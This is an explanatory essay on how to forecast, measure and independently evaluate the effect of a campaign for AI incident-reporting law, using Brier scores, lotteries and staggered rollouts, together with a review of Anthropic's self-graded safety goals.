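The charity starts by listing the steps between its work and the result. For each one it writes a prediction that somebody else could check, a deadline, and the chance of success if the previous step succeeds.

| Prediction | Deadline | Chance if the previous step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 of the 60 members of parliament it briefs publicly support compulsory reporting | June 2027 | 80% |
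| A member introduces a bill with a 72-hour deadline | December 2027 | 75% |
| The bill becomes law | December 2028 | 50% |
| Developers report at least 30 serious incidents | December 2029 | 80% |
| The share of incidents that repeat another developer's known fault falls by a third in a year | December 2030 | 60% |

Each step seems to have at least an even chance of success, but multiplying the five probabilities gives only a 14% chance that the whole chain succeeds. The table also shows that the vote in parliament is the step least likely to succeed.

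The first three steps give a 30% chance of a law. The charity raises this to 35% because the government might introduce its own bill in response to the campaign. It uses no campaign as its baseline and notes that another group would then probably ask for the same law with less money. It puts the chance of a law in that case at 20%. It also names testing AI models for dangerous abilities as the best other use of the $2 million.

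Finally, the charity decides what would count as failure and how it would respond. If fewer than ten of the briefed members support compulsory reporting by the end of June 2027, it will stop the briefings and spend the remaining money on testing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to set triggers that people can observe. For example, if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

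The exact wording of a prediction matters because it determines which events count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The charity should likewise decide in advance whether a law with a 30-day deadline would count as success.

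### Forecasting what happens with and without the strategy

The charity now has two conditional forecasts, a 35% chance of a law if it campaigns and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The difference, 15 percentage points, is the effect it expects the campaign to have.

Suppose it campaigns and the law passes in time. The first forecast's Brier score, or squared error, is then

(0.35 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.4225.

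If the law had failed, the score would have been 0.35<sup>2</sup>, or 0.1225. Lower scores are better, so the charity scored worse when the campaign succeeded than it would have with a forecast of 50%. A single score is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. If 35% of such campaigns succeed, a charity that forecasts 35% each time will average 0.2275 over many campaigns. Exaggerating the forecast to 60% for donors would worsen that average to 0.29.

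Nobody can score the 20% "no campaign" forecast, because the charity did campaign. The charity could have written 5% instead and doubled its claimed effect from 15 to 30 points, with no risk of being proved wrong, so someone with no stake in the campaign should estimate the baseline. A funder choosing among many similar campaigns could also fund half of them by lottery and score the "no campaign" forecasts for the rest.

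A lottery would also solve another problem, which is that the decision to act can itself give forecasters information about the law's chances. Suppose that without a campaign the law has a 45% chance if ministers are friendly and a 5% chance if they are hostile, and that a campaign adds five points either way. If the charity campaigns only when private talks show that ministers are friendly, an outsider should forecast 50% if it campaigns and 5% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are accurate, but the gap between them is 45 points, while the campaign's effect is only five. The charity can also avoid this problem by telling forecasters what it learned in the talks before they make their forecasts.

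The same problem affects the most detailed conditional forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For American cybercrime losses in 2031, the median was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. These differences don't show what a law that slowed AI down would achieve. Progress might be slow because the technical problems are hard, and that difficulty could also make later systems less dangerous. A law would slow progress without making the problems any harder.

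Forecasts conditional on particular policies are less developed. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop that combined four scenarios for 2030 with probability forecasts to look for the actions most likely to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasters access to developers' code and research notes so that they can estimate the chance of disasters if a company went ahead. A high estimate would trigger regulation. But if regulators then stopped the company, nobody could score that estimate, so only forecasts low enough to let a company proceed could be tested.

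It is also hard to know whose forecasts to trust. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts and the rest people with strong forecasting records. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. So an evaluator can't simply defer to either group.

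### Building in a comparison

A campaign for a national law happens only once, but the campaigners can still assign parts of it at random. Suppose a charity can afford to brief only 60 of the 120 undecided members of parliament, so it chooses the 60 by lot. When parliament votes, 36 of the briefed members support the bill, compared with 27 of the others. The briefings therefore gained an estimated nine votes.

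If the bill passes by 156 votes to 144, seven members changing sides would have defeated it, so the briefings may well have decided the result. This gives some evidence about the baseline, which the Brier score couldn't provide. But the margin of error for the briefings' estimated effect runs from about two votes lost to 20 gained. Briefed members may also have persuaded unbriefed colleagues, which would make the estimate too low.

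Political scientists have run experiments like this in real legislatures. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator voted for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

Governments can also use a lottery to decide which places start first. Mexico did this with Progresa, a programme that paid poor families whose children went to school. The lottery assigned 320 villages to join in 1998 and 186 to join more than a year later. The economist Paul Schultz compared the two groups and found that the payments raised school enrolment by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Nobody had to go without the programme permanently for the sake of the study.

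The charity could write a staggered start into its bill, with 20 developers chosen by lot to join the reporting system in January 2029 and another 20 a year later. Suppose the first group has 12 repeated faults in 2029 and the second has 18. Even if the system made no difference, the first group would do at least this well by chance about 18% of the time. An evaluator would also have to search both groups' internal logs, because developers that don't yet have to report incidents will seem to have none.

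This work depends on good records, which the researchers studying the surge in Iraq did not always have. The charity should give an outside evaluator its plan and forecasts at the start, then the lottery results, meeting notes and each draft of the bill as they appear. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, has similarly commissioned independent evaluations of its projects and published much of the data.

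### Funders that review their own grants

Some funders publicly assess their own work. The Hewlett Foundation spent about $12 million trying to persuade Americans to choose charities by how well they perform. Its goal was for good information to influence 10% of individual donations by 2015. In 2014 it concluded that it was not on track to meet this goal and ended the effort. A vaguer goal, such as "better-informed giving", would have made it easier to avoid that conclusion.

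Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, scored its staff's forecasts about the grants they recommended. In 2022 it reported an average Brier score of 0.217 on 743 forecasts, slightly better than answering 50% every time. These scores measure how well the staff predicted what would happen after a grant, but not what the grant achieved, because nobody could score a forecast of what would have happened without the money.

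### Anthropic's graded goals

The third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy replaced the company's promise to pause and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", and says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of past goals, so readers can compare each verdict with the goal as first stated.

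| Goal | First target date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways around its safeguards better than outside participants in its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| List what a highly secure, isolated research network would need, and estimate the cost | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution, the document describing how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Largely done, with less adversarial testing than intended, then retired |

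The bug bounty goal is the best designed because it includes a comparison. Anthropic said in February that it would ask whether its own findings were more substantial than those of the outsiders it pays to break its safeguards. It later compared an automated system with the best human entry on eight questions across three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. But Anthropic had not specified these comparisons in the original goal, and it decided for itself what "more substantial" meant. Finding more weaknesses also makes the models safer only if Anthropic fixes them.

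Anthropic described its confidence in this goal as "moderate". A percentage would be more informative because others could score it. One of the company's newer goals is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can hardly fail to meet this goal, so meeting it will be little evidence of whether the company has worked out a good policy.

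Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version, so it is "grading its own homework". But outsiders sometimes review its regular risk reports, in which Anthropic must discuss missed goals. Anthropic has also promised a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, though not of whether they worked. A separate self-assessment, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee its public mission.

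An outside grader may still be biased if the company being graded chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In a two-year experiment, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let someone else choose the evaluators.

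### Three objections to fixed targets

People who know how they will be judged may work on the measure and neglect the goal. Anthropic's first policy required tests of its models at least every three months. Anthropic found that this made teams test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, which Anthropic (2026) lists among its lapses, but it says the extra time produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. In the invented strategy, a regulator that wants to reach 30 reports might start counting trivial faults. The evaluator could guard against this by reading a random sample of the reports, and the charity could avoid tying anyone's pay to the number.

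Publishing a plan can also help opponents. A lobbyist who reads that the vote in parliament is the weakest step will concentrate on that vote. Anthropic leaves details out of its public roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers, and gives the full version to its permanent staff and board. The charity could deposit its plan with the evaluator and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. When the charity later releases the plan, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. The evaluator should check that the charity registered only one plan, because otherwise the charity could register several and release only the most flattering.

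The objection that fixed measures penalize sensible changes of plan is harder to answer. If the government introduces its own reporting bill in 2027, the charity should probably help to improve that bill, even though it will then miss its own target. It can record the change and the reason on the day it decides, and let the evaluator grade both the old plan and the new one. A change made after the result is known may still be wise, but it deserves more suspicion. Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks ten days before the deadline, explaining that other security work would do more good. But it retired the constitution goal 18 days after that goal's deadline, when it already knew which parts it had missed.

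### When evaluation isn't worth the cost

Suppose a full evaluation costs $150,000 and the charity is considering a second $2 million campaign in a neighbouring country. If there is a 20% chance that the evaluation would lead the charity to cancel the second campaign by showing it to be useless, the expected saving is $400,000, so the evaluation is worth buying. If the charity has already signed the contracts, or would go ahead whatever the evaluator found, the saving is zero. The evaluation would then be justified only if it might change someone else's decision, such as that of campaigners in another country.

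A useful check can stop being worth the effort. Anthropic reviewed a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, and stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that its other checks had missed. That is reasonable if the other checks are good. But a review meant to catch rare faults will usually find nothing even when it works, so it makes sense to repeat it occasionally. Anthropic has rerun it once since, and again found nothing.
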